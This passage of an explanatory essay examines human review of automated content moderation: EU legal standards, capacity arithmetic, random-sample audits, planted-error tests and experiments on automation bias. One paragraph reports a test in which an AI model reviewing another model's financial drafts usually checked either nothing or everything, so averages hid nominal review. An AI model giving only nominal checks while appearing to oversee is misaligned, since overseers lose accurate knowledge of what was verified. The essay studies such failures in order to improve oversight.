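The DSA also requires platforms to be diligent, objective and proportionate when they enforce their terms, and to handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way. Because Article 14 refers to fundamental rights, human-rights law can help interpret these standards. The European Court of Human Rights developed its case law for states, so its judgments don't bind platforms directly, but they suggest what a reviewer should be able to do.

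In *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights explained that discrimination includes failing, without good reason, to treat people differently when their situations differ significantly. A moderator who removes every use of a slur, including by members of the group it targets, could discriminate in this way even while applying the rule consistently. On this view, a non-discriminatory complaints process needs reviewers who can recognise such differences and have the power to act on them.

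Such power needs limits, and the requirement to avoid arbitrariness can supply them. In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), a case about police searches, the Court objected to broad discretion without adequate safeguards. Applied to moderation, this would mean letting reviewers consider context within clear guidelines and requiring them to give reasons. That partly answers the worry that the human discretion Fischman-Afori describes would lead to unequal treatment.

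The other standards mostly concern how a platform should divide its resources, and none sets a minimum number of minutes per case. Timeliness depends on the case. The Court described news as "a perishable commodity" in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), so a platform should review a removed news report quickly but may take longer over a complicated dispute. Diligence depends partly on what a company can do, so one that builds its own classifiers can reasonably be expected to involve experts in training and testing them. Proportionality supports more careful human review when the penalty is severe, such as the loss of an account.

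For some content, EU legislators have written more specific rules:

- Copyright: the complaint process must include human review of decisions to block or remove uploads. The EU Court of Justice has treated this as one of the safeguards that protect lawful uploads from mistaken filtering.
- Terrorist content: under a 2021 regulation, platforms that use technical tools as specific measures against such content must have effective safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification. This duty can apply before any complaint. The same regulation generally gives platforms one hour to comply with an official removal order, which leaves little time for careful review.
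- Journalism: under the European Media Freedom Act, very large platforms must give recognised media services reasons before they suspend or restrict them under their terms, and normally 24 hours to reply. The Act does not expressly require a human reviewer here, but a prior hearing is of little use if nobody considers the reply.

### When involvement is more than a token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies well beyond platforms, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point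 of view and contest the decision.

Moderation can fall under this article. Posts and account records are usually personal data, and suspending an account affects the contract between the user and the platform. Losing an account that provides most of someone's income is clearly a significant effect, while having one comment hidden usually isn't. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also treats effects on a user's income as relevant in its 2024 guidance on content moderation.

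Article 22 could therefore give some users a right to human intervention in their own case, which the systemic reading of Article 20(6) denies them. They can invoke it if a platform defends an automated suspension as necessary for its contract. The platform might reply that the DSA authorises automated moderation and supplies its own safeguards. This is reasonable, since the DSA regulates automated decisions in detail without prohibiting them, but regulating them is not quite the same as authorising them.

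Companies could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone press a button at the end of the process. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018. They say oversight should be meaningful and carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They also say companies should record in an impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

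In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that it had only helped prepare the decision and that the bank had made it. The Court disagreed, citing the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not invoke it.

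The reasoning could extend to a moderator who nearly always follows a classifier. If the classifier's score determines the outcome in practice, a platform may not be able to avoid Article 22 just because a person clicked "remove". But frequent agreement alone cannot show that the score determines the outcome, since the moderator may agree because the classifier is accurate.

In April 2023 rulings on Uber and Ola drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what people had contributed to the companies' decisions. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, and the drivers had not had a chance to be heard. It also ordered Ola to explain how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles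 in automated decisions about drivers.

The Uber ruling is especially useful for moderation because an account deactivation resembles a platform ban. It also means that a company must produce evidence of what its review team did, not just assert that the team exists.

The UK has since written the distinction into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU rule does, with the strictest limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by significant automated decisions keep the right to be informed, make representations, obtain human intervention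 and contest the result. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may become more precise or weaker without a new Act.

A company has to answer different questions under these tests, and most of the tests do not list the documents that would answer them. The last column below gives the evidence that would naturally answer each question.

| Test | Question | Relevant evidence |
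|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Did qualified staff supervise complaint decisions, and did software alone decide them? | Staff qualifications, written procedures, records of who or what decided |
| EU data protection guidelines | Could the reviewer change the decision, and did they consider all the relevant data? | The impact assessment, the reviewer's powers, the case file they saw |
| *SCHUFA* | Did the final decision depend heavily on the automated score? | Outcomes at different scores, instructions on using the score |
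| Amsterdam *Uber* ruling | Was the staff's part more than symbolic? | Notes of what staff examined, contact with the person affected |
| UK Act of 2025 | Was there meaningful human involvement in taking the decision? | What the person did before the decision, how much profiling contributed |

A company could produce much of this evidence without showing that its reviewers ever catch mistakes. It could show that only with reviewers' results on cases with known errors, which none of the tests expressly requires.

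### Why the AI Act mostly does not apply

Article 14 of the AI Act describes the reviewer's task more fully than the DSA does. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that reviewers can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

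These duties do not normally apply to content moderation, because it is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final text left them out. Recital 118 instead refers to the DSA's risk assessments for AI models built into very large platforms. The Commission could add moderation to the list only by fitting it into an area the list already covers, such as employment or democratic processes.

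Under the employment category, software that monitors moderators' performance, or assigns their work according to their behaviour, may be high-risk even though the software that removes posts is not. Moderators could then benefit from human oversight that the users whose posts they review do not get.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the duties for high-risk AI apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

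### Duties when writing rules, enforcing them and generating content

At the rule-setting stage, platforms must publish their rules and, if they are very large, assess risks. Article 15 of the DSA also requires them to report on their use of automation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. These reports can reveal a bad policy, but the articles discussed here do not require a named person to approve or justify a threshold before it affects users. Most of the law's protections for individuals apply at the enforcement stage, where a reviewer has the least influence over the source of the error.

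Users have far less protection at the generation stage. Articles 14, 17 and 20 of the DSA concern restrictions on information that users provide. The cartoon of a head of government in prison clothes is the system's output, so a refusal to draw it does not fit these articles well. A lawyer could argue that the prompt is user-provided information and that a service that stores conversations is a host. With that argument, a user whose account is suspended over a prompt might obtain a statement of reasons. It would help less with a complaint under Article 20, which covers only online platforms, meaning services that distribute users' content to the public. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to help either, since refusing one cartoon rarely has a significant effect on the person who asked for it.

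The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, do not require human involvement in individual outputs. EU law mentions human review of generated content mainly in rules for publishers. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it as AI-generated, unless it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Media services that want the special protection of the Media Freedom Act must declare that they don't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. These provisions concern human review of content before it reaches the audience and don't give anyone a way to challenge the model's instructions.

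A user whose chatbot refuses to draw the cartoon may therefore have no legal right to an explanation or a review. If the chatbot draws it and a large platform removes the user's post, the user can demand reasons, complain under Article 20 and take the dispute to an outside body.

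## What formal models say about capacity, rare errors and sampling

EU law requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints but sets no minimum time for each case. A platform can therefore give its reviewers more cases than they can properly consider. Simple arithmetic shows when that happens and how it affects the number of errors they miss.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses three quantities. V is the number of items that need human review in a given period, L is the time a reviewer needs to review one of them properly, and C is the total reviewer time available. Reviewing everything properly takes V × L hours, so it is possible only if

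V × L ≤ C

Suppose a team has 5,000 hours a month for review and a proper review takes three minutes. The team can review 100,000 items a month. If 200,000 arrive, it must either leave half of them unreviewed or spend half as long on each.

If a share p of V items contain an error and reviewers detect a share d of those errors, they find Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). Suppose p is 5 per cent and a proper review detects 80 per cent of errors. With 100,000 items, all properly reviewed, the team finds 4,000 of the 5,000 errors and misses 1,000. With 200,000 items, half of them unreviewed, d falls to 40 per cent, so the team still finds 4,000 errors but misses 6,000.

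Missed errors have risen sixfold, but the team finds the same number of errors as before, so managers who judge it by that number would see no change. Naito argues that institutions are prone to this mistake because they can respond only to the errors they observe.

Spending less time on each item isn't a safe alternative. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. More accurate software may not solve the problem either. If volume triples while the error rate halves, the number of errors still rises by half.

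### Why hiring only postpones the failure

A platform could respond by hiring more reviewers. Naito shows that this works only for a time if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while the workforce grows by a constant number of people. Let g be the yearly growth rate of the workload, a the number of reviewers added each year as a share of the original workforce, and s the ratio of capacity to workload at the start. The workload catches up with capacity after t years, when

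(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

The left side grows exponentially and the right side grows linearly, so the left side eventually exceeds the right for any values of s and a.

Suppose a team starts with twice the capacity it needs and its workload grows by 30 per cent a year. Without hiring, it runs out of capacity after 2.6 years. If it adds a fifth of its original workforce every year, it lasts about five and a half years. Each doubling of a fixed workforce adds another 2.6 years but costs twice as much as the doubling before it. Halving the workload's growth to 15 per cent a year would let the team that never hired last almost twice as long. Hiring alone can keep up indefinitely only if the workforce grows by at least the same percentage each year as the workload.

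The proof is sound, but Naito calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis", meaning nobody has yet fitted it to an institution's records. He built the model for patent examination, court filings and academic peer review, and only some of its assumptions hold for moderation.

| Assumption | Does it hold for moderation? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can submit material, so volume can outgrow the staff | Yes. Posting is far easier than filing a patent application. |
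| A person or organisation must answer for errors | Largely. In the EU, the platform has legal duties whoever or whatever made the decision. |
| No mechanical check can show whether a decision is right | Mostly. Software can confirm that two files match, but not that the file belonged in the bank. |
| Errors can cause severe or irreversible harm | Sometimes. A missed threat or a lost account can, but most deleted comments do not. |
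| Every item needs human review | No. The platform chooses which posts people see. |
| The workload grows at a compound rate | Unknown. |

Naito's evidence of growth comes from other fields. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. Generative AI could also increase the number of posts and help users write appeals, but this doesn't establish how fast moderators' work grows from year to year. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) treats arrivals in a moderation queue as stable, but only over minutes or hours, so they could still double within a few years. Naito's result therefore describes what sustained growth would do to moderation, without predicting that growth.

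Human reviewers cannot check every item. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from spring 2023 that work out to about 4 million Facebook posts a month for each reviewer.

Platforms therefore send only a small fraction of posts to people, and they can meet the capacity condition in any month by sending fewer. Reviewers may then have plenty of time for each case while most errors occur in posts that nobody reviews. Naito's remedy is to cap the amount of work that enters review, which platforms in effect already do. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but it makes the choice of which posts to review crucial.

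### Choosing cases by confidence

Platforms commonly send reviewers only posts with mid-range classifier scores. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewer time as long as most of the classifier's mistakes are among those posts.

Lykouris and Weng identify two weaknesses in the method even when the scores are accurate on average. First, posts with the same features can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a phrase that is usually harmless but occasionally a serious threat may need review more than a mildly rude phrase whose score is close to the threshold. Second, fixed thresholds do not adjust to how many posts are already waiting, so they send reviewers too many posts on a busy day and too few on a quiet one. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a person when the expected harm of relying on the software outweighs the delay that another case would cause. Their model assumes that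 reviewers are always right, so it cannot show what happens when review is poor.

The order in which posts are reviewed also matters. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which has two co-authors at Meta, models queues so overloaded that some posts never reach a reviewer. It suggests that waiting briefly to see whether a new video becomes popular can be better than reviewing it immediately. In simulations based on the viewing histories of YouTube videos, with invented probabilities that each video broke the rules, the paper's method needed 11 to 20 per cent fewer reviewer hours than existing methods to prevent the same number of harmful views. By Naito's formula, if the workload grew by 30 per cent a year, the growth would cancel out even a 20 per cent saving in about ten months. The method aims to reduce views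 of posts that break the rules. A wrongly removed post gets no views, so restoring it would not count as a benefit by this measure.

A more basic problem is that software can be confident and wrong. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public safety benchmarks. All six were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied. Hu then calculated the error rate in the items left to the software if people reviewed the half on which each model was least confident. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3 per cent over all the items to 8.4 per cent in the half left to the software. For OLMo-2-7B, it was still 24.7 per cent in the half it was most confident about.

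Engineers can rescale the scores to match the model's accuracy more closely. In Hu's tests, this reduced the mismatch by a factor of 2.8 to 6. On a platform with a fixed threshold, it would also send more posts to reviewers. But rescaling leaves the posts in the same order, so a team with time for 10,000 posts would still review the same 10,000.

These percentages will not carry over directly to a platform, because the six models are small and now dated, and harmful posts are much rarer there than in Hu's test. But any method that selects doubtful cases will miss errors the software makes with high confidence. Hash matching is the clearest example. If someone adds a permitted picture to a bank by mistake, the software correctly identifies every copy and removes it with full confidence, as happened with an entry in one of Meta's banks.

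In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. It combines several confidence measures with the language model's own flags for unclear evidence or policy. They tested it on decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini about English texts. Standard confidence measures sent more than 330 of roughly 900 decisions to people, and the combined cost of reviews and missed errors was higher than with no review. The second model sent 148 decisions to people and cut that cost by about 70 per cent compared with no review. On videos in 12 languages the gains were smaller, and for some language models there were none.

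These savings depend on how much an error costs. Bachar and colleagues based that cost on the business a company would lose when errors drove customers away. Assigning a higher cost to the harm suffered by users who lose a post or an account would justify more reviews. Their system does offer one way for individual cases to change the policy. If the language model labels the evidence unclear, the case goes to a senior reviewer, but if it labels the policy unclear, the case can prompt a change to the guidelines. Cases in which the model confidently applies a bad rule get neither label.

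Choosing cases for review by the classifier's confidence also distorts what the platform learns. Lykouris and Weng point out that posts the software does not send to review never receive a human label. The classifier's mistakes on those posts therefore can't be used to train it, and they don't appear in the platform's statistics unless users complain.

### What a random sample adds

A random sample gives every removal the same chance of review, whatever the classifier's score. The following example uses invented numbers to compare random sampling with an appeals system.

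Suppose one rule causes 1,000,000 removals a month and 5 per cent of them, or 50,000, are wrong. If 10 per cent of the people wrongly affected appeal and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, reviewers restore 4,000 posts and 46,000 stay down. The rule remains the same, so it causes another 50,000 wrongful removals the next month.

Reviewers must also consider appeals from people whose posts did break the rule. If these people appeal at the same rate, there are 100,000 appeals in total, which take about 16,667 hours at ten minutes each. The overturn rate is then 4 per cent. If only 2 per cent of them appeal, there are 24,000 appeals and the overturn rate is about 17 per cent. The rule's error rate is the same in both cases, so the overturn rate is a poor guide to it.

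Now suppose that the platform takes a random sample of the removals instead. The number it needs is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p at 5 per cent and e at one percentage point, n is about 1,825. If the platform drew many such samples, about 95 per cent of them would give an estimate within one point of the true rate. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 304 hours. Glancing at every removal for 30 seconds would take 8,333 hours.

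The sample should contain about 91 wrongful removals. Experts can look for a common cause among these, such as a phrase that the classifier misclassifies. If correcting it halves the error rate, the correction prevents 25,000 wrongful removals the next month. That is more than six times the number of posts that the appeals restored, and the benefit continues for as long as the correction works.

The sample would hardly need to be larger if the rule caused ten million removals, because the formula does not depend on the total. An audit can therefore avoid the problem Naito describes, since its workload stays almost the same as the number of decisions it covers grows.

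The weakest assumption in the example is that the correction halves the error rate. A sample can measure the error rate precisely without revealing its cause, and a platform that knows the cause may still decide not to change the rule. The experts may also miss errors. If they overlook a fifth of them, the estimate will be about 4 per cent instead of 5, and a larger sample will only make the wrong figure more precise. Ghanem (2026) predicts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that sampled audits will catch errors more effectively than requiring approval for every action when volume is high. But the paper concerns software security, and Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

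Lykouris and Weng raise a different objection, that setting reviewers aside to label posts can waste capacity because those reviewers cannot help when the main queue is busy. In their system, the software chooses additional posts whose labels would help it most, and it keeps only one such post waiting at a time. This may be a better way to train a classifier, but it is a worse way to measure one because the software's own estimates determine which posts people see. For a regulator who wants to know how often a rule goes wrong, a random sample is worth the extra reviewer hours.

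### What the sample misses

In the example, staff could reverse the 91 or so wrongful removals the audit found, but about 49,900 would remain. The platform could restore many more posts by applying the corrected rule to the previous month's removals, though some users' posts would still have been down when they mattered.

A sample of removals also contains no harmful posts that the platform left up. The platform would need a separate sample to find those, and it would have to be large because such errors are rare. If one in 1,000 of the posts left up breaks the rules, a random sample of 1,825 will contain about two violations. A platform could find more by sampling heavily from posts with middling scores, but it would also need to sample some with low scores, because the classifier's confident mistakes are among them.

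Small groups raise a similar difficulty. If posts in one language make up 1 per cent of removals, the sample will contain only about 18 of them. Suppose the true error rate for that language is 20 per cent, four times the overall rate. The estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way, so the audit could easily miss the problem. The overall error rate would not reveal it either, because so few of the removals are in that language.

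Stratified sampling is a partial remedy. The platform divides the removals into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Estimating a 20 per cent error rate to within five points would require about 246 cases and take 41 hours. When the platform calculates the overall error rate, it weights each group by its share of all removals, so the additional cases do not distort the result.

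Review time rises with the number of groups. Twenty samples of that size would take 820 hours, and combinations such as language and type of post would soon require many more. The platform must also know which posts belong to each group. It can usually identify a post's language or the rule that led to its removal, but it may not know a user's ethnicity or dialect, and collecting that information creates privacy risks. Hu's benchmark reports no error rates by group or dialect. Auditors can use appeals and complaints from affected communities to decide which groups to examine.

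### Measurable signs of nominal review

An audit also makes it easier to check the reviewers. Naito warns that an overloaded institution can look healthy from outside because its staff keep approving cases and reporting the usual totals. Some may approve cases in batches, and others may judge a case by the submitter's reputation instead of its content, but neither habit shows in the number of cases closed.

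One sign of trouble is an override rate near zero when the machine is known to make errors. An independent sample can be used to estimate the machine's error rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 randomly chosen removals under the rule in the example and reverses none. About 20 of them should be wrong, and a reviewer who caught 80 per cent of errors would reverse about 16, so someone reviewing properly would almost certainly reverse at least one. With only 20 removals, zero reversals would mean little, because the same reviewer would have a 44 per cent chance of reversing none.

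A reviewer's override rate must be compared with the machine's error rate on the cases that reviewer receives. Someone who gets only doubtful cases should override the machine more often than someone who gets a random selection. A matching rate does not prove that the reviewer is doing good work, because they might be reversing correct decisions and leaving errors in place.

Another sign of nominal review is that reviewers spend less time on a case than a proper review needs. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, but the platform also has to find out how long a proper review takes. Naito suggests plotting error rates against workload and setting a workload limit below the point where errors begin to rise. If accurate reviewers need ten minutes for a certain kind of case and the median is 30 seconds, most reviews of that kind are probably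 nominal. The platform should compare similar cases, since a copy of known spam may need only a few seconds.

An average can hide reviews in which nothing was checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model reviewed another's drafts of company financial figures and could look up the original accounts. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything, so the average suggested a moderate amount of checking that hardly any review did. The test doesn't show that people behave the same way, but it does show why a platform that uses AI to check AI, or employs human reviewers, should look at the full range of review times and not just the average.

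The most direct sign of nominal review is a reviewer's failure to catch errors that the platform planted as a test. Both Ghanem and Naito recommend such tests. If reviewers receive 50 decisions that the platform knows to be wrong and catch only five, their review is largely nominal, whatever their override rate or review time. If they catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

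Planted errors are especially useful when real ones are rare. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will see about one error in a working week. People tend to overlook errors they seldom encounter, and judging that reviewer from real errors alone would take many months. The planted cases should look like ordinary ones, and the set should include correct decisions so that a reviewer who reverses everything does not get a perfect score. The platform must also make sure that no planted decision affects a real user.

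If the platform defines an error as a departure from its written policy, a reviewer who applies a bad rule exactly as written will still get a good score.

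## What experiments show about people who check machine decisions

Psychologists have long used planted errors to study why people miss a machine's mistakes. They give participants a task and a machine that is usually right, then record what participants do when it is wrong.

### Omission and commission errors

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch gauges and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

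The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Skitka calls it an omission error when people miss a problem because the machine did not detect it.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and only one student followed none. Following a wrong instruction in this way is called a commission error, in which a person does what the machine says without checking other evidence, or despite evidence against it.

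The students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Telling moderators that a classifier makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop them from accepting those mistakes.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it. A manager who looked only at the totals would be right to keep the aid but might not notice that people had become much worse at handling its failures, which is largely what platforms employ reviewers to do.

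In moderation, upholding a wrongful removal is a commission error. Leaving a threat up because no software flagged it is an omission error, which even an alert moderator cannot prevent if they see only flagged posts. Alberdi (2009), who reviewed research on alerting systems, argues that the term "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the operator, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

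The aid in Skitka's experiment failed at a fixed rate, with six missed events and six wrong instructions in 100. That is high compared with a queue in which the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. The experiment shows that people miss occasional failures, but not how much more often they would miss them if failures were that rare.

### When people and AI do better together

A reviewer improves on a machine only if they correct more errors than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined how often this happens by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

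The table shows the average differences as Hedges' g, which expresses them in units of standard deviation. By convention, about 0.2 is small and about 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
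| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in tasks that required a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In experiments, AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one research team that used the same design for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent.

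Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the results. It implies that a platform should send people the cases they judge better than the software does, such as a slur that may be an insult or a joke between friends. A reviewer who judges a kind of post less accurately than the software does may make the final decisions worse.

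Most of these experiments used older AI systems. As language models improve, AI may become more accurate than human reviewers on more kinds of content, and ordinary review would then lower accuracy more often. But accuracy is only one reason to have a reviewer, and a company might accept some loss of accuracy to give users a hearing.

Results also varied widely around these averages, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. Whether the AI explained its output or reported its confidence made no significant difference to the results. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but it could easily have been due to chance.

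### Making people answerable

Holding people responsible for their decisions might make them more careful, even if explanations don't. Experiments on this usually test social accountability, which is people's expectation that they will have to justify their conduct to others. In a thesis on accountability in work with automated systems, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that it can improve performance. In that experiment, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, but accountability for other goals did not have the same benefit.

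In an earlier series of studies with similar results, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance (*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, 1996).

A moderator can be highly accountable and still have little reason to check the classifier's decisions. If managers ask moderators how many posts they closed but never about wrongful removals, the moderators are accountable for speed. More pressure of that kind would probably make them follow the classifier more often.

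Results were less encouraging when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Holding the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but the researchers found this in a later analysis of the data, and it may simply mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

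An experimenter's instruction may also affect professionals less than students because professionals already feel responsible for their work. If that is true of moderators, a new rule that they must answer for their decisions may change little unless it also changes what their managers check.

### Making people write reasons

Requiring written reasons is the remedy closest to what many laws and company policies rely on. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested it in a university data science course. Students each wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it.

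The researchers had designed four of the eight to be flawed:

- One offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references.
- One recommended a source of data that had nothing to do with the proposal.
- One drew an illogical conclusion from the possible results.
- One put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which was wrong for this kind of document.

In a randomised comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected suggestions, and some also had to write a justification for each choice. Students who had to justify their choices accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent among those who did not. They also accepted more of the sound suggestions, 86 per cent compared with 81 per cent, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

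This is good evidence that having to give reasons can reduce uncritical acceptance. But the students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and Tao and colleagues found that many of the justifications were superficial. Some students lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaws. A moderator who doesn't know the dialect a post is written in could likewise write a fluent justification for the wrong decision.

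The remedy probably worked better in the experiment than it would on a platform, for two reasons. Half the suggestions were flawed, so any student who looked closely would soon have found a problem. The students were also deciding about their own work, whereas moderators judge strangers' posts.

Writing a reason also takes time. Snapchat moderators in an experiment described below took about 18 seconds per post. Typing a 15-word reason at 40 words a minute takes more than 22 seconds, so even a single sentence would more than double the time per case. Under Naito's capacity condition, the same team could then handle fewer than half as many posts. The requirement is much more practical for appeals, account suspensions and audit samples than for a whole queue.

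### Reasons written by a language model

A platform could avoid that extra work by having a language model draft the reason, so that the reviewer reads an argument for the machine's decision instead of writing one. Most experiments on this suggest that reading such an argument makes people more likely to accept the machine's decision.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation with no explanation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, the rationales increased reliance on the AI. Lane and colleagues warn that such rationales may also lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. Similarly, moderators might remove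 a satirical post that looks like a violation if the AI gives a plausible rationale for removing it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. On average, people who read explanations relied more on the AI's predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none. Persuasive explanations also caused large swings in how long people took to decide.

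*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an exception. People answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5 per cent, those who also read explanations by experts scored 55.5 per cent, and those who also read explanations by a language model scored 72.5 per cent. This last group accepted 89.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers and correctly answered 47.5 per cent of the questions it got wrong.

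The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Some explanations of moderation decisions can be checked the same way, such as that a post contains a phone number. But if the explanation is that the author meant to humiliate someone, the reviewer may not be able to tell from the post alone whether that is true.

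The LSAT result also shows how much depends on the machine's accuracy. Let a be the share of the machine's decisions that are right. If reviewers keep 89.2 per cent of its right decisions and correct 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, the accuracy after review is

0.892a + 0.475(1 − a)

This calculation gives 72.5 per cent when a is 60 per cent, as in the experiment, and about 87 per cent when a is 95 per cent. Above about 81 per cent, the reviewers would do more harm than good. People would probably overrule a more accurate machine less often, which would reduce the harm, but the calculation shows why a reviewer who catches nearly half of all errors can still make the results worse.

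Some machine-written reasons are meant to make people think about the relevant features of a case, not to show how the machine decided. *From Text to Trust* (2025) proposes a system in which one model makes a recommendation and a language model writes a justification for it without access to the first model's reasoning.

None of these experiments tested reviewers who sign reasons drafted by a language model. Tao and colleagues' students had to produce the argument themselves, and that effort may be what helped them. A reviewer who only approves a draft skips most of that work.

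### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy changes when people see the machine's answer, not how the answer is explained. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes methods that help people understand how reliable the AI is from methods that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes the procedure Sterz and colleagues discuss, in which reviewers form a view before seeing the machine's answer.

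*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) also lists having people make an initial decision and delaying the AI's recommendation among the methods researchers have studied. It cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which delays, or having to ask for the AI's help, made people more critical of its suggestions.

Having moderators make an initial decision before they see the classifier's verdict would also let a platform see when the verdict changes their decision, for example from leaving a post up to removing it. If such changes are usually mistakes, showing moderators the verdict is doing harm.

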